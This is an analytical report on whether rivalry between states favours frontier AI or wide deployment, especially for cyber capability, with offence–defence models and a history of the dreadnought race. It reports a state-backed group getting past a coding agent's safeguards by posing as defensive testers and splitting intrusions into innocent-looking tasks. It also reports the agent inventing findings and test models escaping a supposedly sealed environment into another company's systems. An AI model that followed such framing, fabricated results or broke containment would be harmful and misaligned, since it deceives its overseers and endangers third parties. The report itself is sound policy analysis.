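# Whether rivalry between states favours building frontier AI over deploying it widely, above all for cyber capability

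## Frontier models, wide deployment and cyber capability

States that compete over artificial intelligence (AI), above all the United States and China, can try to build the most capable models in the world or to get good models into use across the economy, the civil service and the armed forces. A country needs some of each, since a model has to be built before anyone can deploy it. But money, computing power and official attention are limited, and in computer security the two aims can conflict directly. A model that finds unknown flaws in software would help every hospital and water company that has such flaws to repair, but it would help an attacker just as much. A government may therefore want to keep the model for its own side. The question is whether rivalry between states pushes them towards the frontier and away from wide use. Governments faced versions of this choice over battleships,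 radar, missiles and secret codes long before AI.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A general model can perform a wide variety of tasks, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition to set its scope. The report is a survey of research with advisers from more than thirty countries and international organisations. Cyber capability, the ability to find, exploit or repair weaknesses in computer systems, is one of a frontier model's many skills.

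Deployment means putting a model into use, whether by a few chosen users or by the public. Diffusion is the slower spread of a technology through an economy, a government or an army until ordinary users rely on it. A company can deploy a model in an afternoon, but diffusion depends on people having time to use it. A water company, for example, may have an account with an AI developer but no staff with time to act on what the model finds. Diffusion is also very uneven. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week, with over half the population using AI in some countries and probably under a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

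### Kinds of release

Developers can release a model in four ways. The most cautious is internal only, where the company keeps the model for its own staff and tests, but the model can still escape containment. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an accident that OpenAI, a leading American developer, disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI was running several of its most capable models in a test environment it believed was sealed, with reduced safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests). The models found a previously unknown flaw and got into the systems of a separate company, Hugging Face.

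In a restricted release, the developer gives the model only to approved users, usually for a stated purpose such as defence. Anthropic, another American developer, released Claude Mythos this way, giving it to selected defenders first.

In a general release, anyone who signs up can use the model, usually for a fee, but it stays on machines the developer controls. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, close accounts, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 this way. Willison (2026) pointed out on 30 April that it was comparable to Mythos at finding security flaws and, unlike Mythos, was available to anyone.

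An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on their own machines. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users benefit because they keep their data to themselves, can adapt the model to their own tasks, pay only for computing and need not worry that the provider will change or retire it. But developers cannot recall a model once they have released its weights, and users can remove its safeguards and run copies where no one is monitoring them.

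"Wide use" covers two policies with quite different risks. General release lets millions of people use a model, but the developer can still shut off access. Open-weight release ends that control, because anyone, including a rival state, can run their own copy.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

Any large program contains mistakes. Some are security flaws, which let an outsider make the program do something its maker never intended, such as release data or run the outsider's commands. An exploit is a method, often a short program, for taking advantage of a flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so called because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

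The remedy for a software flaw is a patch, a correction issued by the software's maker. Someone has to find the flaw and tell the maker, who then writes and tests the patch. Every organisation that runs the software then has to install it, which can take far longer than the earlier stages. An update may break other programs, so careful organisations test it first. Some machines cannot stop running for an update, and some old equipment no longer gets updates. Meanwhile the danger may grow, because anyone who studies a published patch closely can learn what was wrong with the previous version.

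AI has sped up the first stage far more than the last. In November 2026 Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security, described large technology companies fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that the volunteers and firms who maintain Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. A patch protects an organisation only after someone installs it. By December, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC wanted organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours.

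The same model can serve attacker and defender because both search for flaws in the same way and differ in what they do after finding one. Meserole (2026) called the skill inherently dual-use in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, and listed finds that predate the models of 2026. In summer 2024 an AI system in a contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a very common database program. In 2025 researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days with the leading models of the time, and Google's Big Sleep system found roughly 20. Meserole concluded that defenders should get such abilities first, as one might expect from the head of the Frontier Model Forum, which the large AI developers fund. British officials have tried this. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said in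 June 2026 that models were finding flaws in government systems that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find, according to Witts (2026), in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government account of weekly sessions in which teams scanned the state's own public code, cautions that a high test score does not necessarily mean that a model will find and fix real flaws.

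The offence–defence balance is how much a given investment helps an attacker compared with a defender. It depends heavily on how long defenders take to install patches, because an attacker needs only one working exploit and one unpatched machine, while a defender has to reach every machine. A better model therefore helps defenders less than it seems to, unless they also have the staff and habits to use what it finds, and those come with diffusion.

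### What frontier models have done to computer networks

Until 2025, the known malicious uses of language models mostly involved assisting attackers, for example by making fraudulent emails more convincing or speeding up the writing of malicious software. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reported a larger case. In September the company had detected a group, which it identified as sponsored by the Chinese state, using its coding agent Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

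The operators had built software that divided each intrusion into small tasks that looked legitimate individually. They got past the model's safeguards by posing as employees of security firms doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that the model carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the serious steps. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a human operator for two to ten minutes. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The model also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as new discoveries, so the operators had to check everything.

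Most of the tools were ordinary ones that anyone can download. The group did not need a Chinese frontier model, because it rented an American one that was on general release. This may be the most awkward fact in the case for a government thinking about rivalry, because the products its companies sell widely are also available to the other side's spies.

Woodward and Rogoyski summarise results that the NCSC published in March 2026 from a simulated attack on a company network. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. The best model of early 2026 managed nearly six times more steps than the best model eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model completed the attack. The attacks were also noisy, so an organisation watching its network would have had a fair chance of noticing them.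 teiss' *Chaos or control* adds that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 of the simulation's 32 steps.

Those findings went out of date within weeks. Mythos finished the 32 steps in three of ten attempts in April, and GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten soon afterwards. Anthropic had expected another company to need six to eighteen months to release a comparable model, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos succeeded in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. AISI rates cyber tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and the same post says it had estimated in February 2026 that the length of task models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend.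 In July, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, finished the 32 steps once in ten attempts.

These networks were small and weakly defended, so it was unclear whether the results would carry over to better-defended ones. AISI then built a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both of these OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run, while the company's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs at a median cost of $168, and its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. Some doubt remains about how far these results carry over, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the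 network was smaller than a typical company's, and no security team was on duty to notice the intruder.

AI-assisted attacks outside the laboratory have risen too, though mostly with less capable tools. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The agency said attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks the agency saw. David Chismon, one of its chief technologists, nevertheless expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

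Frontier capability thus comes into wide use within months. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models it had tested performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Early access to a frontier model gives defenders a head start of roughly four to seven months. That helps an organisation a good deal if it can find and repair its flaws within half a year, but very little otherwise.

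### What it means to prioritise the frontier

People who say that a state or company "prioritises" frontier models may mean any of three things. The first is where money and computing power go. A developer needs chips both to train its next model and to run the current one for customers, and chips being used for training cannot serve customers at the same time. The second is timing, since a government can want the best model now and plan to spread its benefits later. The third is access, meaning who is allowed to use the best model once it exists.

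A developer can favour wide use in how it allocates computing power but favour the frontier in how it grants access. For example, it could use most of its computing power to serve ordinary customers and still reserve its strongest model for a short list of approved organisations. The reverse would be true of a developer that put nearly all its computing power into training and then published the weights. Much of the disagreement about whether a country is "racing to the frontier" may come from some writers judging by computing power and others by access.

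Even a clear preference for the frontier does not show that rivalry between states caused it, because a state may race its rivals while its companies race for profit. Woodward and Rogoyski describe developers that carry heavy debts, need constant new investment and compete to be seen as having the world's leading model, since nothing fundamental stops one of them from overtaking another. GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos in a few weeks, and both models came from American companies. These commercial pressures would exist even if China had no AI industry.

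Better evidence of rivalry would be officials naming the rival as their reason at the time, a programme that changed course in response to news from abroad, or public money for work that no company would have paid for. Companies' appeals to national competition deserve less weight, because a firm that wants subsidies or lighter regulation has reason to make them whether or not it believes them.

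## Why rivalry might favour the frontier, and why it might favour wide use

People who favour building frontier AI think even a short lead over a rival is very valuable. Others favour wide use because they think most of a country's strength and weakness lies in ordinary organisations, and building a better model does not ensure that those organisations will use it.

### The case for the frontier

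The case for the frontier begins with the idea that a state's security depends on how its abilities compare with those of the states that threaten it. An improvement that every country shares therefore makes none of them safer. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe the commercial version of this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Where one party's gain is another's loss, a tiny advantage can bring a large reward, as when a slightly faster trading program takes profits that slower ones miss. Espionage can work the same way, since a spy who tries to use a software flaw the day after it is patched gets nothing.

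But a state's relative position also depends on how exposed it is. A state that halves the number of its own vulnerable networks gains on its rival even if its ability to attack doesn't improve. Building up can also backfire, because one state's efforts to protect itself can frighten another into arming, which political scientists call the "security dilemma". Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, argues that a state should build up when its circumstances require it, but that a build-up poorly matched to those circumstances makes the state less secure. Relative security is therefore a reason to compete, but not necessarily at the frontier.

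An exploit may stop working as soon as the target installs a patch, whereas a tank bought this year will probably still work in ten years. In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets calls cyberweapons transitory for this reason, and argues that their short life benefits great powers and requires a different pattern of funding from conventional weapons. A state that wants working cyberweapons has to keep finding new flaws, and the best model is likely to find them fastest.

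How quickly exploits lose their value depends on the target. As *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* points out, an attacker can reuse a weapon, even on the same victim, until the victim notices the attack, finds the flaw, works out how the weapon operates and installs a patch. A stealthy design lengthens that period. An old exploit is nearly as good as a new one against an organisation that takes a year to install updates, so a constant supply of new flaws matters mostly against well-run targets.

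A short life might also make such weapons a poor investment. Smeets records in the notes to *A matter of time* that the political scientist Erik Gartzke drew this conclusion, and that others disagree about when owners will use such weapons. Martin Libicki expects them to save a weapon until they most need it. Andrew Krepinevich expects them to use it before it expires, which would make a lead in finding flaws dangerous during a crisis. Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev think the timing depends on the type of weapon and whether the stakes stay constant.

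Pilz and colleagues give the reason for thinking that whoever has the best AI model will find the flaws first. In their model, developers spend money on computation, which produces performance. As chips get cheaper and algorithms more efficient, any given level of performance costs less to reach, which they call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The same budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

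Suppose a model must reach a certain level of performance to find serious flaws in software. The biggest spender gets there first. A mid-sized company gets there later, and eventually an individual can afford it too, but by then the biggest spender has moved further ahead. The biggest spender therefore gets each new capability, including the dangerous ones, before anyone else. It can use that lead to find and repair flaws before people with weaker models exploit them, though a state could equally use it to attack.

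Pilz and colleagues list several conditions that would weaken the leader's position. On some tasks, better performance eventually brings little practical benefit, so followers catch up. A leader that publishes its model's weights gives the capability away, and a rival's spies may steal them. Some capabilities may also favour attack so heavily that a better model cannot protect anyone; they suggest biotechnology as an example. They conclude that the leader should use its head start to help protect everyone else, which makes the frontier valuable largely because of what the leader distributes afterwards.

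The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that an attacker is unlikely to have found the same flaw as a defender. If so, finding a flaw first matters less than it seems, because defenders spend much of their effort repairing flaws that no attacker would have used, and an attacker who finds a flaw may be able to use it for years.

### Whether a lead could become decisive

All these objections assume that a lead is temporary. The boldest argument for the frontier is that an AI lead might grow until nobody could catch up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung set out the reasoning in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), although they oppose racing. AI systems already do much of the engineering for new ones. If better models speed up the building of still better ones, progress could keep accelerating, in what is known as an intelligence explosion. The first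 country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent people, might soon have AI far more capable than that. Some writers think that such a country could dominate the world, for instance by locating every hostile submarine or building an impenetrable missile defence.

If this is right, a few months' lead is enormously valuable, and a government would be foolish to spend money on patching water companies' software instead of pursuing that lead. American politicians have taken up the idea. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

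However, a lead becomes decisive only under several conditions. The leader's research has to accelerate more than its followers' does. Its discoveries have to become working equipment, and sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement, production and integration into existing practice. The rival must fail to find a countermeasure, and the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against an extremely capable AI. The leader must also keep its models secret, and other analysts expect espionage to make any advantage brief. The need to turn discoveries into equipment is a particular problem for the frontier case, because procurement and integration are forms of diffusion, and a country that neglected them could struggle to use even the best model in the world.

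A decisive lead may still be possible. A government might put the chance at one in twenty and still decide that it cannot let a rival get there first. Rendall and colleagues reply that racing also brings large dangers, because the rival may win, the fear of falling behind may cause a war, and people may lose control of the AI. They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so if the United States raced, it might provoke China to do the same.

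*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a prize for coming first affects safety when n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team therefore values a rival's success as much as its own when e = 0, and no more than a disaster when e = 1.

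Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that trims its precautions gains a slightly better chance of winning, but it also accepts a greater risk of disaster if it wins. The teams stop trimming when the two effects balance, at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at full precautions if that figure is 1 or more. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity in the two-team race removes the danger entirely, because winning is then not worth any extra risk. A higher μ also makes the race safer, since it means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

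More information can make the race more dangerous. If the two fully hostile teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds. A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking more risks, and a leader takes more risks when it knows a rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that building trust, sharing technology and merging projects would reduce the danger in most cases. Their model cannot show that states would choose to race, because it assumes that teams are already racing for a single prize and have nothing else to spend their effort on.

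*Arms Races*, a 1958 paper by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, gives a much older reason to doubt that leads in technology last. It distinguishes quantitative races, in which states compete to have more of the existing kinds of weapon, from qualitative races, in which they compete to introduce better kinds. In a quantitative race, costs mount for both sides and the more determined state can pull steadily ahead. A qualitative race tends to return to parity, because each new kind of weapon makes existing weapons less valuable and lets the rival start again from nearly the same place. Huntington therefore thought quantitative races were more likely to end in war.

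Competition over frontier models is largely qualitative, and GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos in a few weeks, though both came from the same country. Wide use is closer to a quantitative race, since it depends on how many copies of a model a country can run and how many organisations rely on them. Unlike an ordinary weapons build-up, it can strengthen a country's defences, for example by keeping hospital software patched, while posing little threat to a rival.

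### The case for wide use

The historical case for wide use rests on earlier general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) examines their military effects. Such technologies keep improving, spread into many different uses, and bring their full benefits only when people change other things around them. For example, factories that replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor saved very little energy. The big gains came later, when owners rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

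Ding and Dafoe argue that armed forces follow the same pattern. Over decades, electricity gave them searchlights, submarine engines, equipment for aiming guns and wireless sets for coordinating fleets, and it raised the output of the factories that supplied them. The armed forces that gained most could draw on the engineers and power stations of a strong civilian electrical industry. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, which was a frontier achievement, but it had little electrical industry to build on. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

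Ding has since extended the argument from armies to the rise of great powers. Ding argues that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy than by dominating a few leading industries, and that this spread requires many ordinary engineers. Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to train such people for AI.

In 2010 the political scientist Michael Horowitz explained why some armed forces adopt military innovations and others do not. He emphasised money and "organisational capital", roughly a force's capacity to change how it trains, promotes and fights. A rich state can buy new equipment and still fail to use it well if its senior officers built their careers on the old methods. Ding and Dafoe accept that such factors explain who adopts a particular innovation, and add that a strong civilian industry helps an army with every innovation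 that depends on the same general-purpose technology.

Ding and Dafoe disagree with Horowitz and others about how fast technologies such as AI spread between countries. Horowitz suggested in 2018 that countries that are behind will catch up quickly, because private companies develop these technologies and the initial costs are fairly low. Ding and Dafoe expect the leaders' advantage to persist, because countries that are behind lack the industrial base. Both could be right about AI. A country can download an open-weight model, but it can't as easily get thousands of engineers who know how to fit the model into a power company's systems. If so, a lead in diffusion would last much longer than a lead at the frontier, which is a strong reason for a government to invest in diffusion.

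The weak point in this argument is timing, because electrification took decades and an AI-assisted intrusion takes hours. A theory about industrial strength is little help to a government that expects a serious attack this winter. AI may also spread through organisations faster than electricity did, since a capable model can do some of the work of installing itself, although busy managers still have to make the decisions.

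Evidence from computer security points in a similar direction. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, compares the benefits and costs of attacking with those of defending. The costs on both sides depend on how complicated the task is and how well the organisation handles complexity. On this account, attackers often seem to have the advantage because their aims are simple and defenders manage their systems badly. Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's nuclear enrichment plant attributed to the United States and Israel, had a more complicated aim. The attackers had to learn how particular centrifuges worked, which engineers rarely write down. Slayton estimates that the operation probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the Iranian programme by less than three months.

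Slayton also argues that a state need not neglect defence to stay ready to attack, because both require the same skills. People who test their own country's networks by trying to break in gain practice they could use against another country's. A state that keeps flaws secret so it can exploit them later leaves its own infrastructure open to them. The overlap in skills considerably strengthens the case for wide use, because a state that chooses defence gives up less military capability.

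AI weakens part of the argument, however. Skilled labour was the main cost on both sides of Stuxnet, and models now replace some of it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that attackers who can use AI in place of people will launch far more attacks, a particular concern for organisations that are slow to modernise. The knowledge needed to sabotage a machine may stay scarce for longer than that needed to break into an office network, so Slayton's conclusion holds up better for attacks on physical equipment than for theft and extortion.

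Healey (2021) argues in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* that attackers have had the overall advantage for decades. But the remedy Healey proposes, defences that work at scale across the internet, is also a form of wide use. Slayton doubts that any judgement about cyberspace as a whole makes sense, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) supports that doubt. It collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and finds that AI would strengthen some, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged.

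### How the balance changes as both sides invest

Two mathematical models make the disagreement more precise. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens when attacker and defender both increase their efforts. In their example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because the enemy walks round it, but extending it along the whole border may make it very effective. Doubling the spending therefore much more than doubles the protection.

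Their model of zero-days works similarly. A system contains N flaws. The attacker's effort A and the defender's effort D are measured in the number of flaws each would expect to find. The attacker gains a zero-day only when it finds a flaw that the defender has missed, so as long as neither effort exceeds N, the expected number of zero-days is

A × (N − D) / N

When both sides put more effort into finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two sides tend to find different flaws. Further effort helps the defender, because few flaws remain to find. With ten flaws and two units of effort on each side, the attacker can expect 1.6 zero-days. The figure rises to 2.5 at five units each, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten.

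The formula also shows where an extra unit of effort has the most effect. When each side puts in three units, one more unit of attack adds 0.7 of a zero-day, while one more unit of defence removes 0.3. When each side puts in seven, one more unit of attack adds 0.3, while one more unit of defence removes 0.7. A state therefore gains more from improving its attack in the early stage and its defence in the later stage. Better models push both sides towards the later stage, though nobody knows how far along they are.

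The formula assumes three things: the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, nobody adds new flaws, and discoveries rise in proportion to effort until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe relax these assumptions and find that the basic pattern still holds. The defender does better if the discoveries overlap, which may well happen with AI because two sides using similar models could find similar flaws. Rescorla's old doubt would then be much weaker. New code makes defence harder, because the defender has to find flaws faster than programmers create them.

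The formula ignores the time organisations take to install patches, which is its most important simplification for the choice between frontier and wide use. If half of a country's organisations are a year behind on updates, the country might find nine flaws in ten with a very good model and still be in the part of the curve that favours attackers.

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) considers a single defender with many "surfaces", meaning places where an attacker might get in, such as email or a system for logging in from home. Its central quantity, R, is the increase in the chance of a breach from one more unit of the attacker's AI, divided by the decrease from one more unit of the defender's AI. If R is above 1, the attacker's next unit has a larger effect than the defender's, and below 1 the reverse is true. In the ten-flaw example above, the same kind of ratio would be 7/3 when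 each side uses three units and 3/7 when each uses seven.

Before either side has invested, Bono's ratio is

R₀ = α × N^ρ / [δ₀ × s × (1 + γ(N − 1))]

Here N is the number of surfaces, and α is the effect of the attacker's first unit of AI, which depends on frontier progress. The initial effectiveness of the defender's AI is δ₀, and s is the breadth of the warning signs the defender can collect and process. The symbol ρ measures how thinly extra surfaces spread the defender's attention, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), and γ measures how much a warning on one surface helps the defender spot trouble on the others, also from 0 to 1.

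An example with invented numbers shows why γ matters so much. Let α be 1, δ₀ × s be 2 and ρ be 1. With one surface, R₀ is 0.5 and the defender has the advantage. With ten surfaces, R₀ is 5 if no warnings are shared and 0.5 if sharing is complete. The defender keeps the advantage across ten surfaces as long as γ is above about 0.44. A defender can therefore make up for a great deal of complexity without a better model by connecting what its staff see in different places.

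A complication in Bono's paper is that attackers adapt to whatever defences they meet, so their investment also makes the defender's AI less effective. A defender who has installed more AI gives the attacker more to undermine. R therefore rises as the defender invests, and may not stay below 1 even if it starts there.

The model has one attacker, one defender and identical surfaces, and it takes γ as given although sharing warnings costs money. R compares only the next unit of effort on each side, leaves out what that unit costs, and does not determine who wins. Bono also argues that organisations spend too much on private defence, which partly diverts attackers to their neighbours, and too little on sharing warnings, which helps everyone. That claim is the most relevant one to a government, but it rests on economic reasoning outside the model. Sharing also helps less when attackers compromise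 a supplier's software, because they reach its customers automatically and warnings help only with what the attackers do next.

### A worked illustration

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two rival states each have 20 hardened organisations, with defences at level 5, and 80 ordinary ones, with defences at level 3. An attack succeeds if its level is higher than that of the organisation's defences. Both states can attack at level 5, so each can break into the other's 80 ordinary organisations but none of its hardened ones.

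One of the states has money for a single project. It can build a better model and raise its attack from level 5 to level 6, which lets it break into the rival's twenty hardened organisations. Or it can raise the defences of fifty of its own ordinary organisations from level 3 to level 5, which protects them from the rival. If a hardened target is worth h ordinary ones, the better model is worth 20h and the wider defence is worth 50, so investing in the frontier is the better choice only if h is greater than 2.5.

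Suppose the state plans for twelve months, and the rival neutralises the lead after six by improving the defences of its hardened organisations. The better model is then worth half as much, so h has to be greater than 5. In general, if the lead lasts t months out of twelve, h has to be greater than 30/t. With a lead of four months, about the shortest gap that AISI measured between closed and open-weight models in mid-2026, a hardened target would have to be worth more than 7.5 ordinary ones.

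That standard may be easy to meet for an intelligence agency, which might value one foreign defence ministry above a hundred water companies, but it is hard to meet for a government that mainly fears hospitals and power stations will stop working. Two governments with the same money and models could therefore reasonably choose differently.

The example treats access to a rival's organisation as equal in value to protecting a similar one at home, which many governments would dispute. It also treats the better model purely as a weapon, although the state could use it to find flaws in its own systems. And it assumes the wider defence lasts all year. If the rival reached level 6 after six months and used its new model for attack as well as defence, the fifty improved organisations would be exposed again. The benefits of both projects would then have lasted six months, and the threshold would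 return to 2.5.

Attackers also have limited time and staff. If the rival can handle only thirty intrusions a year, protecting fifty organisations may not reduce the number of break-ins, because thirty ordinary ones remain open. The benefit would then depend on whether the state protected the organisations that mattered most. The same limit applies to the better model. It adds twenty targets to the eighty the state could already reach, but the state may not have had time to attack all of those eighty.

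Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that the same money buys either project. A government can pay a single company to build a frontier model. Raising the defences of fifty organisations requires fifty sets of managers to find staff, interrupt services and install updates, and many of them do not answer to the government. A state could favour the frontier because it is easier to buy, even when hardened targets are worth little more to it than ordinary ones.

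## Battleships: Britain and Germany, 1905–1914

In 1905 Britain had the largest navy in the world, and its government measured naval strength mainly by counting battleships. Under the "two-power standard" of 1889, the fleet had to be at least as strong as the next two navies combined. The Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, reckoned that this required building four large armoured ships a year. It then built HMS Dreadnought, which made its existing battleships look out of date. Within a few years Britain and Germany were competing to build more ships of the new kind.

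### A ship that made the others obsolete

A typical battleship of 1900 carried four heavy 12-inch guns and a mixture of lighter ones. Its piston engines gave it a top speed of fifteen to eighteen knots, but were liable to break down if the crew ran them hard for long. Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns and could fire eight of them to one side, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War. It was also the first battleship with steam turbines, which were lighter and more reliable than pistons and let it sustain almost 21 knots.

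Heavy guns of a single size were easier to aim at long range. By the early 1900s navies expected to fight at about 6,000 yards, far enough that gunners had to see where their shells splashed before correcting their aim. When guns of several sizes fired together, nobody could be sure which splash came from which gun. Longer-range torpedoes were also on the way, which gave captains another reason to keep their distance and rely on their heaviest guns.

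Older battleships were too slow to catch a dreadnought, as the new type came to be called, or to escape from one. Britain lost the most from this because it had the most older battleships. Britain and Germany both started from nothing in building dreadnoughts, much as Huntington later said rivals do in qualitative races generally.

The new ship was not much more expensive than the old ones. Ships of the Lord Nelson class, the last of the older type, cost about £1.5 million each, and the official figure for Dreadnought was £1.68 million, according to Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*. World War 1 Naval Combat's *Dreadnought Class Battleship* gives £1,785,683. Even at the higher price, Dreadnought cost about a fifth more than a Lord Nelson and could fire twice as many 12-inch guns to one side, so the cost of the ship per gun fell from about £375,000 to £223,000. This comparison slightly overstates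 the new ship's advantage, because the Lord Nelsons also had powerful 9.2-inch guns. Sir William White, a former chief designer for the navy, argued in 1906 that the official cost was far too low, because a ship built so quickly must have used parts paid for in earlier budgets.

### Fisher's reasons for going first

Admiral Sir John Fisher became First Sea Lord, the professional head of the navy, in October 1904. The economy was slowing, defence was getting more expensive, and the Liberal government that took office a year later wanted money for old-age pensions. Ross describes Fisher as unusual among admirals in accepting that the country needed to save money. Fisher hoped to keep Britain's lead at sea with fewer, better ships.

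Fisher therefore scrapped obsolete ships in large numbers. This cut running costs, cleared space in the dockyards and released sailors for modern ships. McLay connects the policy with Fisher's reform of the reserve, which kept ships ready with partial crews. Fisher was especially scornful of the small, old cruisers that policed the empire, because they could neither fight nor outrun a modern cruiser. Using a single size of heavy gun was also expected to save money, because the navy would need fewer kinds of gun and ammunition. At this stage the navy was paying for better ships by keeping fewer of them, and its total budget fell.

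Fisher's defenders also argue, with good evidence, that other countries were about to build such ships anyway. In 1903 the Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti published a plan for a battleship with twelve 12-inch guns, and an American naval officer proposed a similar ship with 11-inch guns. Japan began a ship designed for twelve 12-inch guns five months before Britain began Dreadnought, but ran short of the guns and fitted only four. The United States started design work in 1904.

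However, none of these countries was close to finishing a ship. Portsmouth dockyard laid down Dreadnought in October 1905 and completed it in December 1906, when battleships normally took two years to build. The Americans laid down their first two dreadnoughts in December 1906 and did not complete them until early 1910. Britain may well have brought the new type forward by three years or more.

Critics at the time accused Fisher of throwing away Britain's lead in older battleships. The historian John Brooks makes a similar case in *Dreadnought* (2007). Britain's usual policy had been to let others take the risk of innovating and then respond, which it could do because its yards built faster than anyone else's. Brooks argues that Fisher abandoned this policy and provoked the rivalry the Admiralty wanted to avoid, and that a modest improvement on the existing design would have kept Britain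 safe and delayed the race.

Ross replies that more Lord Nelsons would have been pointless, because Britain had already ordered the Invincible class of battlecruisers. These had the same heavy guns as Dreadnought, with thinner armour and a speed of about 25 knots, and would have made the Lord Nelsons look just as outdated. But the Invincibles were Fisher's innovation too, so the same question applies to them. Brooks seems to have the stronger argument about timing. Britain had reason to keep a design ready, since other countries would eventually build such a ship, but it could have waited to build its own until one of them started in earnest. Waiting had a drawback, though, because the yards needed regular orders to keep their workers and equipment, and the only other battleship design available was the Lord Nelson.

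### From one ship to a race in numbers

Ross suggests that Fisher hoped such fast construction would stun rivals into hesitating, but Germany did not hesitate for long. Its navy minister, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, had been building a battle fleet since 1898. He wanted two large warships for every three British ones, which he reasoned would force Britain to treat Germany as an equal. In early 1905 the German naval attaché in London reported that a new class of battleship was coming, and by the autumn Tirpitz had decided to match it.

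In 1906 the German parliament passed a law approving dreadnoughts, at a rate of three large ships a year. A second law in 1908 raised the rate to four for the next four years (Bönker 2015, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*). The first German dreadnoughts entered service in 1909, with 11-inch guns and old-fashioned piston engines. Britain therefore had dreadnoughts for about three years before Germany did.

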